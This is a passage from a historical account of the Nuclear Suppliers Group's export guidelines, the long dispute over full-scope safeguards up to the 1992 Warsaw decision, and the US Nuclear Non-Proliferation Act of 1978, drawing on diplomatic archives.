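The Soviet Union was fairly easy to persuade. It was not yet a large exporter, and it had sponsored the NPT jointly with the United States. But American officials worried that it would object to being the only Communist state among American allies, so they planned to describe the first seven members as the core of a larger group that could include Soviet allies. By 21 December, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. Japan had not replied, and West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, in particular France.

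### What France wanted in return

President Gerald Ford raised the matter with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in Martinique in December 1974. Giscard feared creating another COCOM, the committee through which Western governments restricted strategic exports to Communist countries. He complained that COCOM had taken three years to clear one sale of electronics to Poland. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger replied that once the suppliers had settled common safeguards, each could sell as many reactors as it liked without asking an international body for permission. He added that the Americans only wanted to avoid "competition in safeguards". When Giscard asked whether they could limit the flow of nuclear materials, Kissinger said only that he thought they could slow it down.

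French diplomats accepted the first two of the five points, according to the summary of a British briefing, *Page 16 from FCO 66751* (2023). They opposed requiring buyers to make a general commitment to non-proliferation or accept safeguards on their whole fuel cycle, and they were wary of special conditions for unstable regions. They showed interest in safeguards on plants that a buyer copied from an earlier delivery.

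France had its own reasons to take part. Lord and Iklé expected it to dislike the spread of nuclear weapons, which would reduce its standing, and the spread of enrichment plants, which would compete with those it was building. It also bought highly enriched uranium from the United States. But the French worried about how a suppliers' group would look to countries outside it, and did not want to be accused of helping exporters "gang up" on states that had stayed out of the NPT.

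Washington also offered France commercial encouragement to attend the London talks. A September 1975 White House memorandum by Elliott and Lodal of the National Security Council staff shows that the Americans had promised to be sympathetic to three French requests. France wanted easier COCOM approval for reactor sales to the Soviet bloc, less American control over French firms working under US licences, and a softer rule on the uranium left over when the Soviet Union enriched fuel for Western customers. The first two mattered because France hoped to sell the Soviet Union six to twelve power reactors. Elliott and Lodal expected the French to see concessions on these points partly as a reward for attending.

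In February 1975 the French said they would submit a paper, wait for the American response and hold more bilateral talks before reaching a decision, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of conversation, 'French Participation in the Nuclear Suppliers Conference'* (1975). Their foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, then asked for assurances. Kissinger assured the French ambassador on 18 April, and also in a letter, that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be informal and confidential.

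The seven met in London five days later, on 23 April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council*, written before the second meeting in June, gives that date. The National Security Archive gives 25 April, and some reference works put the start of the group in February or November. The memorandum is the best evidence of the three because Elliott and Lodal were preparing the American position at the time.

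The delegates found that they already agreed that a buyer should promise not to make a nuclear explosive with its imports, accept IAEA safeguards on them, guard them properly, and pass them on only under the same conditions. They disagreed mostly about enrichment and reprocessing exports. France did not object to multinational plants, but it would not make these exports depend on safeguards over all the buyer's other nuclear activities. West Germany generally supported France, and the other governments would not accept stricter conditions than France did.

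### What the assurances cost

Because the suppliers decided by consensus, the most reluctant government could block a proposal. French officials had predicted that the talks would produce the "least common denominator", and George Vest, who ran the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, acknowledged that such talks worked that way. By September 1975, according to Stewart, the British believed that four of the seven governments wanted safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities and that two more would agree if France did. France still refused, and the proposal failed.

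Elliott and Lodal considered whether the United States should push harder. They thought it could probably isolate France and West Germany, but it had little leverage over either through its own nuclear exports. Ford had already promised Giscard much of a separate programme of special nuclear assistance, so withholding it would have meant breaking his word. Kissinger had also assured the French that he would not isolate them, and the talks might have collapsed if he had tried. The two advisers recommended accepting the weaker rules, and they were probably right, because a stricter agreement without France and West Germany would have covered five suppliers at most and left out two countries that were then selling reprocessing technology.

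The promise not to reopen signed contracts protected some of the deals that had alarmed Washington. France could go ahead with its sales of reprocessing technology to South Korea and Pakistan under the rules that Elliott and Lodal expected. American officials could still object, but they had to use whatever influence they had with the buyer or the seller directly.

Confidentiality helped French diplomats at home but caused trouble almost everywhere else. In October 1975 the Financial Times published an account of the negotiations. American and British officials met on 29 October and worried that they might lose French cooperation because of it, according to the summary in *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023). Elliott and Lodal worried instead that the public knew enough about the talks to expect a ban on exports of reprocessing plants, when no ban was coming. The suppliers would also need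 their own companies to follow the rules, which the companies would struggle to do without seeing them.

### West Germany's sale to Brazil

On 27 June 1975, eight days after the second London meeting ended, West Germany and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. It covered up to eight power reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Brazil had not joined the NPT, and its position at the IAEA in 1972 had shown that it did not accept the American view of peaceful nuclear explosions. It had first wanted gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, but the Dutch government vetoed that sale, so West Germany offered a different enrichment process.

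News of West Germany's negotiations with Brazil had reached Washington before the first London meeting and made French participation more urgent, since West Germany would not join without France. The Americans pressed Bonn to tighten the safeguards, with some success. Brazil accepted IAEA inspection of the transferred plants and of any plant it built over the next twenty years using the same physical or chemical process. Canada had obtained far weaker safeguards at CIRUS. But Brazil would still receive the technology for both routes to weapons material, and inspections could not take away the knowledge it gained.

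West Germany's sale survived only partly because of Kissinger's promise on existing contracts. Elliott and Lodal wrote in September 1975 that the rules then under negotiation would permit it. In January 1976, Elliott and Marcum told the White House in *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum of the National Security Council* that the final guidelines would not have stopped such a transfer either. West Germany could therefore have signed much the same contract a year later without breaking the rules.

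The contract also made West Germany less willing to accept stricter rules. At the suppliers' meeting of June 1976, the United States asked for a "long term and stable regime of restraint" on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to the archive's summary of *George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'* (1976), the French were supportive, but the West Germans were uneasy, partly because of Brazil. By April 1977 the West German government had decided to go ahead with the export licences.

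France had moved further. Elliott and Marcum reported that it had decided not to export reprocessing technology in future and was apparently reversing its planned sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea. They thought the London talks had made both governments more aware of the danger. That is plausible, but the United States was also pressing South Korea directly to give up the plant, so the talks alone do not explain the change.

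### The guidelines clause by clause

The seven reached agreement on 5 November 1975, at their fourth meeting in London, after concessions by the United States, Britain, Canada and France, according to *Pages 7-14 from FCO 66759* (2023). A working group under Van Doren settled the list of controlled items on 1 and 2 December, subject to approval by the governments. Canada and Japan had argued at the November meeting that the guidelines should apply to sales to every country (*Pages 44-47 from FCO 66758*, 2023), but the final guidelines covered only exports to states without nuclear weapons. Britain had entered the talks determined to protect its position as a nuclear weapon state and to spare its nuclear industry unnecessary burdens.

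Before a supplier exports a listed item, the buyer's government must formally rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. India had used a loophole for "peaceful" explosions, which this wording closed. The American draft of June 1975, the State Department's *Discussion Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group*, would also have barred the buyer from using its imports for research on explosives.

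The clause on safeguards required IAEA inspection of the exported items. The list of items came mostly from the Zangger Committee, but the London group added technology, including the know-how to run a gas centrifuge plant, so a supplier could no longer avoid the conditions by sending blueprints instead of machines. If a buyer used imported technology to build another enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, that plant would also come under safeguards.

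This rule on copies was narrower than the one Canada had adopted in December 1974, because it did not cover reactors such as those India was copying at Madras. The guidelines also did not cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

Buyers also had to protect nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage, to levels agreed with the supplier. This requirement helps against thieves and terrorists, but it doesn't stop a government from using its own plutonium in a nuclear explosive, as India did with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor.

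Negotiators weakened the American draft most on the plants and materials that bring a state closest to a weapon:

| Subject | American draft, June 1975 | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Control of enrichment and reprocessing plants | Multinational, with the supplier taking a direct part in decisions and operations | Suppliers encourage supplier or multinational involvement |
| Enrichment above 20 per cent | Supplier must consent | Supplier must consent |
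| Reprocessing fuel and storing plutonium | Only in facilities acceptable to both sides | Suppliers try to obtain joint arrangements where practicable |
| Retransfer to another country | Supplier must consent for every listed item | New recipient gives the same assurances; supplier must also consent for the most sensitive items |

The guidelines also asked suppliers to exercise "restraint" in exporting sensitive technology but did not define the word, so a government could sell a reprocessing plant after long deliberation and still claim to have shown restraint. The American draft would have required the supplier to help run the plant, which might have given it early warning if the buyer tried to remove plutonium. But a supplier inside the plant could also learn its customer's business. The consent rules raised a related problem, and Van Doren's working group agreed that suppliers should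 not use their right of consent to gain a commercial advantage, according to *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023).

The retransfer clause kept the Zangger Committee's rule that a new recipient must make the same promises as the first. For enrichment and reprocessing technology, heavy water and weapons-usable material, the original supplier could also refuse the transfer.

The guidelines were not legally binding. Elliott and Marcum described them as common policies that each government had adopted at the political level, and said they were not an international agreement. Each supplier applied them through its own laws and export licences, as Kissinger had promised Giscard. If a member approved a sale that the others thought reckless, they could complain and consult, but they could not take the dispute to a court.

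In April 1977, Canada proposed binding language on sanctions. According to the FCO file, its "Declaration on Nuclear Transfers" would have required suppliers to suspend nuclear cooperation in serious cases. The other delegations discussed sanctions and drafted some wording. Under the text they eventually published, suppliers are to consult promptly if a buyer explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, and their response could include ending supplies. This gave members a procedure they had lacked in May 1974, though each could still decide for itself whether to keep selling.

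Vest told Kissinger in January 1976 that the guidelines had closed "many of the loopholes and inadequacies" of earlier supply agreements. He warned that the guidelines could not stop a country from developing weapons technology on its own.

### Fifteen members and the "cartel" complaint

The group agreed in November 1975 to admit new members in stages, and sources disagree about which countries joined in 1976. Vest counted five newcomers at the June meeting. Stewart refers to seven invitations but names only six countries: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The seventh is Poland, which the National Security Archive lists for 1976. Switzerland was also invited that year but waited until it had ratified the NPT. It formally joined at the seventh meeting, in April 1977, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). The group therefore gained seven members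 in 1976 and one in 1977, bringing its membership to fifteen.

Every addition raised the question of who else deserved a place. The members considered Australia because of its uranium, but feared they would then have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon. The United States hesitated over Brazil, partly because it did not want to discuss its dealings with Brazil in front of the Soviet Union. In November 1975 the group discussed including customers, possibly among them India and Pakistan, but made no decision. Giscard had told Ford in Martinique that it would be important to include India, and Kissinger had replied that he worried India might start selling nuclear materials itself.

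Countries outside the group saw it as a cartel of states that already had nuclear technology and had met in secret to decide who else could buy it, as the French had predicted. The complaint had some force, since the NPT promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology and the London rules covered exports to those members as well as to countries outside the treaty. But the suppliers did not fix prices or divide up customers, as an economic cartel usually does, and Kissinger had told Giscard that they could go on competing for reactor sales.

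Publishing the rules was the obvious way to answer the charge of secrecy. But in November 1976 the members postponed publication until after their next meeting, according to the Wilson Center's *London Embassy telegram 18324 to State Department* (1976). The State Department was reluctant because publication would reveal that the guidelines did not require safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities. By September 1977 it was more concerned about talk of a "secret cartel", and the group agreed to publish.

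The members wrote to the head of the IAEA on 11 January 1978. The IAEA published their letters and the guidelines the following month as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). Buyers and exporting companies could now read the terms, but the buyers still had no part in writing them.

### Why the meetings stopped

The group met in London on 20 and 21 September 1977 and did not hold another full meeting until 1991. Its members do not appear to have planned such a long break. According to an American assessment of the September meeting, now in the Wilson Center's archive, France had agreed to another meeting, "as necessary", during 1978, and a working group was supposed to report to that meeting.

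The National Security Archive attributes the break to disagreements over the group's next steps, especially whether to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, abandoned Kissinger's caution and pressed for this requirement. France and West Germany resisted. French officials talked about withdrawing and argued that the group had "fully achieved" its objectives. They rejected a deadline for reviewing the safeguards rules because they did not want another meeting at which everyone criticised them.

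French officials gave the British a different reason. They said developing countries already suspected the suppliers of ganging up on them, and another meeting would revive that suspicion without achieving much. Some governments also preferred to wait until after the 1980 NPT review conference, because export controls had become sensitive among the treaty's members.

Stewart puts more weight on a change in American priorities. Carter's main concern was reprocessing, and in 1977 his administration launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a broad technical study of how countries could use nuclear power with less risk of proliferation. Joseph Nye, the official responsible for non-proliferation, reported opposition to another suppliers' meeting before the study was finished. He later told Stewart that the study had in effect put off the dispute over safeguards indefinitely. Nye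 had also recognised that publishing the guidelines and admitting more members might help France argue that the group's work was done.

Stewart's explanation for the length of the break is more convincing. French opposition made a stricter safeguards rule impossible, but it need not have ended the meetings. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue, and France told the British that it would not block a meeting in the autumn of 1977 if members generally wanted one. The United States had started the group and was best placed to reconvene it, but it was now pursuing its main concern elsewhere. French motives remain somewhat uncertain because France has closed its nuclear records to researchers, so historians have to rely on what French diplomats told the Americans and the British.

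Any change to the guidelines required unanimous consent. The suppliers had no meetings at which to seek it, so they entered the 1980s with the rules they had agreed in 1977.

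## Full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply

From their first meeting in April 1975, the London suppliers disagreed about how much of a buyer's nuclear programme inspectors should see in return for an export. They settled this in Warsaw on 3 April 1992, in a text the IAEA published as *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). Under this text, a supplier should not export anything on the trigger list to a state without nuclear weapons unless that state has an agreement in force with the IAEA that brings under inspection "all source and special fissionable material" in its "current and future" peaceful nuclear work.

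Source material is mostly natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is mostly plutonium and enriched uranium. The word "all" extends the condition to material that the buyer mined or made itself, and "future" extends it to plants the buyer has not yet built. The condition is the same for any size of sale, so a country that wants a single listed reactor component has to accept as much inspection as one that wants a whole power station. The 1978 guidelines covered only the exports themselves, the nuclear material made with them and certain copied plants.

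### One buyer under three rules

Suppose a country outside the NPT imports a power reactor and its fuel. It has also built a research reactor the size of CIRUS, which runs on uranium from its own mines, and a plant to reprocess the used fuel. It designed both without foreign help.

Under facility-specific safeguards, inspectors may enter the power reactor. They also account for the plutonium made there, because the Zangger Committee's rule covers material produced in a supplied facility, according to a United Nations (2000) paper for that year's NPT review conference. They have no right to enter the other two plants as long as the buyer keeps the power reactor's fuel out of them.

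The "contamination" rule applies when the buyer mixes the two programmes. In August 1975, according to Stewart, Britain explored a version in which safeguards would extend to any plant through which safeguarded material passed. If the buyer sent used fuel from the power reactor to its own reprocessing plant, inspectors could enter that plant too.

| Plant | Facility-specific safeguards | Contamination rule | Full-scope safeguards |
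|---|---|---|---|
| Imported power reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Home-built research reactor | No | Only if supplied material enters it | Yes |
| Home-built reprocessing plant | No | Only if supplied material, or plutonium made from it, enters it | Yes |

A careful buyer can get around the contamination rule by leaving the power reactor's used fuel in a storage pool and running the research reactor and reprocessing plant entirely on its own uranium. At the rate calculated earlier for CIRUS, this gives the buyer about 9 kg of plutonium a year, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity, and inspectors see none of it. The rule constrains only a buyer that also wants the power reactor's plutonium, or that has one reprocessing plant and needs it for both kinds of fuel.

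CIRUS would have been a borderline case under a contamination rule. The reactor held both Canadian and Indian fuel, so the rule would have let inspectors in. But India could have shut them out again by using up the Canadian fuel and then loading only its own.

Under full-scope safeguards, the buyer must declare the second programme's research reactor and reprocessing plant. Hiding either would break its agreement.

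### The case for the condition

Canada argued strongly for the condition at the suppliers' meeting in September 1975 and adopted it for its own exports in 1976. The Canadians called it "full-scope safeguards", and others kept the name, according to the National Security Archive. Over lunch in Ottawa in October 1975, Trudeau complained to Kissinger about the "role of crass business interests", which he said saw proliferation as insoluble and so wanted to get on with selling. Canadian officials said afterwards that Trudeau believed he had Kissinger's full support, according to *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758*, but Washington was staying out of the dispute to avoid isolating France.

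According to *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023), Britain proposed to the group in November 1976 that all suppliers make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, but neither Britain nor the Soviet Union would adopt the condition unless every supplier did.

The fullest statement of the argument is a letter that Cyrus Vance, Carter's Secretary of State, wrote to his French counterpart in late 1979. The American government has since published it as *Letter From Secretary of State Vance to French Foreign Minister François-Poncet*. Vance pointed out that India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa had each tried to make weapons material in uninspected plants. They could say they were breaking no promise, and still receive foreign help with nuclear power. He wanted suppliers to make them choose between uninspected plants and foreign help.

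That describes the gap in the rules accurately, but the choice is painful only for a country that needs the imports. India had already shown at Rajasthan that it would rather finish a reactor several years late than accept stricter terms.

Vance also argued that the existing rules penalised NPT members. By 1977, 99 states without nuclear weapons had joined the treaty and agreed to inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work. A country that refused to join could buy the same reactor and accept inspections only there. The argument is difficult to answer, because suppliers were in effect offering easier terms to the countries that worried them most.

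He conceded that a supplier might hesitate to demand safeguards on material unrelated to its own exports, but he thought suppliers needed the wider condition to protect those exports too. One reason is that a country with limited uranium can import fuel for a power reactor and keep its own ore for a reactor like CIRUS, which needs only a small fraction as much. Inspectors at the power station would not detect this, because every imported fuel rod would be in its place.

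### What Argentina was willing to pay

Vance told the French that the condition would lose them little business, because few potential customers had not yet accepted full-scope safeguards. But he also mentioned a sale in which the condition had apparently mattered a great deal. Argentina was buying reactors and a heavy-water plant. Canada, West Germany and Switzerland were competing for parts of the order, and only Canada insisted on full-scope safeguards.

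Gerard Smith, Carter's non-proliferation envoy, told Swiss officials in November 1979 that Argentina was prepared to pay half a billion dollars more for West German reactors to avoid the Canadian condition. One of the Swiss officials said instead that Argentina did not believe Canada's low bid because its earlier Canadian reactor had run far over budget. Both accounts are in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Australia* (1979). The two explanations are compatible, and half a billion is probably too high a price for avoiding inspection alone. Tarnoff was more cautious, writing in *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Tarnoff)* (1979) that Argentina had split its order among several suppliers "in part" to escape the requirement.

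Argentina's purchases support the case for a common rule over acting alone. Canada risked losing a contract, while Argentina could still get its reactor with fewer inspections. If all three suppliers had insisted on the same terms, Argentina could have gained nothing by dividing the order. The Swiss replied that a buyer pressed too hard would build its own heavy-water plant and escape all controls. The warning was fair given Argentina's skills, but since Argentina was willing to pay so much extra to import, it presumably did not find building its own plant easy.

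### The French and West German objections

France objected mainly on principle. Its officials said that full-scope safeguards were "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". In March 1977, Brzezinski explained to Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that France did not want to require its customers to follow, in practice, a treaty that it rejected itself.

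The French were right that the inspections would be the same, but a buyer could still refuse the sale and would not have to join the NPT. At Britain's suggestion, the IAEA had drafted a model agreement for countries outside the treaty. Under this agreement, a buyer would put all its nuclear plants and material under safeguards for 25 years, and the safeguards would continue if the agreement ended. However, if every supplier required full-scope safeguards, a country without its own nuclear industry would have to accept them or go without nuclear power.

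France also did not apply its principle consistently. According to *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023), French officials told the Americans during their early talks on the suppliers' group that France would voluntarily require customers to put any future reprocessing plant under safeguards, even one built without outside help. The Americans were relieved, but decided not to tell other governments for fear of offending the French. In the example above, this rule would have opened a later home-built reprocessing plant to inspectors, while the contamination rule might never have done so. France was therefore willing to demand inspection of plants unconnected with its exports, but only as its own policy and only for reprocessing.

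India had called the NPT discriminatory before the suppliers' group existed, and a supply condition that applied only to states without nuclear weapons would extend the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and others to trade. France wanted export rules that treated treaty members and other buyers alike. But the rules of the 1970s already treated them differently, because members had accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities and outsiders had not. Requiring full-scope safeguards would remove this difference among buyers while leaving the nuclear-weapon states exempt. The charge of discrimination was therefore much weaker against the export rule than against the treaty's division.

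French officials also worried about being isolated in the group. That worry had no bearing on whether the condition was a good one, and France could have ended its isolation by agreeing. France was also less alone than it appeared. After the meeting of April 1977, an official warned in a note described in *Pages 13-14 from FCO 66912* (2023) that Switzerland, Italy, West Germany and Japan might oppose the revised rules even if France accepted them. As long as France was sure to refuse, these governments did not have to take a clear position.

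West Germany's position is the hardest to determine. It generally supported France at the first London meeting, according to Elliott and Lodal. The archive's description of a telegram, State Department (1977), lists both countries as opponents of the condition in September 1977. But in an undated memorandum from the same year, *Carter. NLC-7-27-9-2-4* (2021), Brzezinski told Carter that the Germans clearly supported the condition as a joint policy and that only France was blocking it. West Germany may have accepted the principle but been in no hurry to apply it. Its willingness to sell reactors to Argentina in 1979 without the condition fits the telegram better than the memorandum.

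It also had a commercial reason for delay. Brazil, its largest nuclear customer, had all its existing plants under safeguards in 1977 but had publicly rejected any long-term commitment like the NPT. A strict version of the condition could have endangered future contracts there without bringing any more existing plants under inspection.

### Attempts at a compromise

Some British and American officials hoped that the contamination rule might help persuade France to compromise. In a 1975 letter that Stewart quotes, the writer saw "very little hope" of persuading the French to accept safeguards on a buyer's whole fuel cycle. The writer thought they might dislike the contamination rule almost as much once they understood its implications, and might then settle for requiring whole-fuel-cycle safeguards only with sales of sensitive equipment or technology. Under that compromise, our buyer could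 still have imported its power reactor without admitting inspectors elsewhere, but ordering a reprocessing plant would have meant admitting them to all its nuclear facilities.

In September the French proposed their own contamination rule, which would require safeguards on any material produced in an exported plant. They told the Americans that full-scope safeguards were "alien to [their] philosophy", but that this traditional reading of contamination would be "the practical equivalent". The rule was narrower than the British version and fell far short of full-scope safeguards, because a buyer could avoid it by using its own reactor and its own uranium.

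Britain tried again in October and November 1975. Its officials considered letting France make a separate statement of its own policy alongside a common text. They expected Canada to accept this, but thought Japan might object with or without the French statement. The compromise satisfied nobody, and Britain got only a French promise to consider the question later. That promise appears to be the origin of paragraph 5 of the published guidelines, in which suppliers undertake to "jointly reconsider their common safeguards requirements, whenever appropriate" (IAEA). The paragraph set no date, and France could still block any change.

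When Britain raised the matter in November 1976, the Americans could not agree to anything until Carter took office. His officials all favoured the condition but disagreed about its form. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the buyer to join the NPT or sign the 25-year agreement with the IAEA. The State and Defense departments would also accept a clause in the bilateral supply agreement, under which the United States would stop deliveries if the buyer acquired any uninspected plant.

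The bilateral clause was easier for countries such as Brazil and Spain, and perhaps France, to accept. But a buyer could import what it needed, train its engineers, and leave the arrangement once it could manage alone, losing only future deliveries that it might no longer need. The 25-year agreement was designed to prevent this. Carter ticked neither option on the memorandum. Another American formula from 1977 required even less, according to *Pages 47-50 from FCO 66911* (2023). The buyer had to accept safeguards on its existing plants and give advance notice if it planned to build a plant without them.

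In April 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a joint draft of the full-scope safeguards condition. Most delegations supported it, but France did not, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*. The White House still thought agreement was near. On 16 September, Brzezinski (1977) urged Carter to ask the French prime minister, Raymond Barre, to look again for "some formula" on comprehensive safeguards. The group met four days later and agreed only to publish its existing guidelines.

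Several governments then stated their positions in letters attached to the published text. Czechoslovakia and Poland announced that they would supply only countries whose whole nuclear programme was under safeguards, and the Soviet Union promised to keep seeking agreement on the same principle. Vance hoped suppliers would adopt the condition together at the 1980 NPT review conference, with France taking some parallel step, but they did not.

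### Why the suppliers agreed in 1992

By the early 1990s many suppliers had adopted the condition as national policy. The United States put it into law in 1978, and West Germany followed in 1990. Before West Germany's change, a German official named Blankenstein told the British it would have little practical effect because his country already demanded strict safeguards (*Page 37 from FCO 177-779*, 2023). He expected limited exceptions for existing contracts and for items needed for safety, and both later appeared in the Warsaw text. A committee of the 1990 NPT review conference also called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards (NTI, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

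These national rules made a common rule easier to accept, because a government that had already given up sales to uninspected programmes had an interest in stopping its competitors from making them. British officials quoted by Stewart noted after the Warsaw meeting that most members already had some version of the condition, but that "the terms varied and implementation has been patchy".

France had been the main obstacle for fifteen years, but by March 1991 it was ready to change its position. *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023) describes a conversation that May about France's remaining difficulties, which were practical. France had renewable contracts to supply India with fuel, and an agreement in principle with Pakistan that had not yet produced any contracts. It was also deciding whether to join the NPT at once or wait until 1994. The European Community was moving towards a common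 foreign policy, and France, now isolated within it, wanted to join the others for fear of being left alone.

France announced in 1991 that it would join the treaty and formally did so on 3 August 1992, four months after the Warsaw meeting, so it was not yet a member when it accepted the condition. But once it had decided to join, it could hardly keep objecting that the condition imposed the treaty on others.

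The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War gave governments that had not met as a group since 1977 an urgent reason to tighten controls on nuclear exports generally, and the full-scope condition was an old proposal that most of them already applied. Iraq was an odd argument for this particular rule, because it belonged to the NPT and had already accepted full-scope safeguards, so it would have met the Warsaw condition.

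Twenty-seven countries took part in the Warsaw meeting, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 15 July 1992 vol 211 c735W* (1992). In its public statement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) made a special appeal to the new states of the former Soviet Union to accept full-scope safeguards and control their own nuclear exports.

### The two exceptions

The Warsaw text lets suppliers export to a country without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, if they consider the goods essential for the safe operation of an existing plant and that plant is under safeguards. They should tell the other suppliers and, where appropriate, consult them. The exception is there because an accident at an ageing reactor would harm people who had no part in their government's nuclear policy. But each supplier decides for itself what safety requires. NTI notes that Russia sold fuel to India on safety grounds. That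 stretches the exception, because a reactor that runs short of fuel can normally be shut down safely.

The other exception covers existing agreements and contracts, although the text stresses the importance of making all supplies meet the condition. When the group wrote the condition into its guidelines in 1993, it set the cut-off at 3 April 1992, the day of the Warsaw decision. For countries that accepted the guidelines later, the condition applies only to agreements they make after joining, according to the IAEA text. A supplier could therefore sign a long-term agreement with an uninspected programme, join the group afterwards and keep delivering.

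Germany had asked for more precise definitions before the meeting and regretted that the others would not agree on them, according to *Pages 10-11 from FCO 177-779* (2023). Germany was mainly concerned about which exports counted as "significant", but the text is also vague about what counts as an existing agreement. A French fuel contract with India that came up for renewal after 1992 could be treated as an old commitment or a new sale, and so could a first contract under France's earlier understanding with Pakistan.

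Russia used this ambiguity to its advantage. In November 1988, the Soviet Union agreed to build two 1,000-megawatt power reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, but the project stalled when the Soviet Union broke up. Stewart writes that Russian supplies to India in 1994 raised concern that members were not keeping their new commitment. In June 1998, a month after India tested nuclear weapons, Russia and India signed a supplement that revived the Kudankulam project. Construction began in 2002.

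Russia maintained that the 1988 agreement exempted the sale. The United States objected, and there was a reasonable case that the reactors were a new supply, since Russia and India had renegotiated the terms in 1998. The suppliers had no court to settle the dispute. India accepted inspectors at the two reactors, as it had at Rajasthan, but kept them out of the rest of its programme. The suppliers had adopted the full-scope condition six years earlier to prevent this outcome. In 2008 they exempted India from the condition altogether.

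### Inspectors and undeclared plants

Full-scope safeguards also had a limit that rewording the export rule could not remove. A full-scope agreement covers all of a country's nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the government reports it. In practice, inspectors spent their time at the sites the government had declared. They could establish that no declared plutonium was missing, but they had few means of finding an undeclared plant.

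In the example, the home-built reprocessing plant is now open to inspectors, and the buyer can respond by building another in secret. This is harder than running a lawful uninspected plant, because the buyer needs a hidden source of used fuel and cannot order parts openly. If anyone finds the secret plant, the violation is clear. The condition therefore hinders a weapons programme and makes it easier to condemn, even where inspectors cannot detect it themselves.

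In 1994 the suppliers added a rule for buyers that met the formal condition but still looked dangerous. Under this rule, according to NTI, a supplier should approve an export only if it is satisfied that the export will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever agreements the buyer has signed.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts it must report not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts such as centrifuge components, and exports of listed equipment. Inspectors can visit these places and other buildings at nuclear sites, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. They can then compare the reports and ask, for example, why a country that makes centrifuge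 parts declares no enrichment plant.

The agency later built on this by assessing a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one plant at a time. According to the IAEA (2014), it had by then introduced approaches tailored to individual countries only in states under "integrated safeguards", which combine a full-scope agreement with the protocol.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the suppliers have never made it a general condition of nuclear trade. Since 2011 they have required it for exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, with an alternative for countries that belong to a regional inspection system, as Argentina and Brazil do.

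## The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act and the Tarapur fuel dispute

The US Congress began writing its own rules while the London suppliers were still negotiating theirs. In 1976 it adopted an amendment by Senator Stuart Symington that cut off American economic and military aid to countries that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing technology, unless the plants came under multilateral management and the buyer accepted full-scope safeguards. A 1977 amendment by Senator John Glenn of Ohio was stricter on reprocessing, ending aid even if the buyer accepted safeguards. It also ended aid to any country without nuclear weapons that exploded a nuclear device from then on, so it did not cover India's 1974 test. Because both amendments worked by withholding aid, they put little pressure on countries that received little of it.

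On 10 March 1978, President Carter signed a much broader law, the U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978). It set conditions on American nuclear exports themselves, including those to customers that already had agreements with the United States.

### The conditions for an export

Six criteria applied almost at once to exports of nuclear material, reactors and sensitive technology:

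- The IAEA must apply safeguards to the export, to earlier American exports under the same agreement, and to any plutonium made with them.
- The buyer may not use any of these in a nuclear explosive device, or in research on one.
- The buyer must protect the material and plants against theft and sabotage.
- The buyer needs American consent before passing them to another country.
- The buyer needs American consent before reprocessing the fuel or altering it after use.
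- If the United States exports know-how for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, the same conditions cover whatever the buyer builds with it.

Several of these requirements, such as the ban on explosives research and the consent rule on reprocessing, went beyond the London guidelines. Congress imposed them only on buyers of American nuclear exports.

Partners that agreed to renegotiate were exempt from the two consent rules, on retransfer and reprocessing, for up to 24 months. The president could then extend the exemption a year at a time for a "group of nations". The relevant group was Euratom, whose older agreement gave the United States no veto over reprocessing. Presidents renewed its exemption every year until the mid-1990s.

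Full-scope safeguards were a separate condition, which Congress delayed so that the president could negotiate with the countries it would affect. It covered any licence application filed more than 18 months after the Act became law, and earlier applications if the first export "would occur" at least 24 months after that date. The president could waive the condition if refusing an export would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. Congress then had 60 days in session to overrule the waiver for a first shipment of fuel or a first reactor. If it did, exports to that country would normally stop until the next Congress; otherwise, the president had to return to Congress after a year. The condition and the waiver remain law under the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures*.

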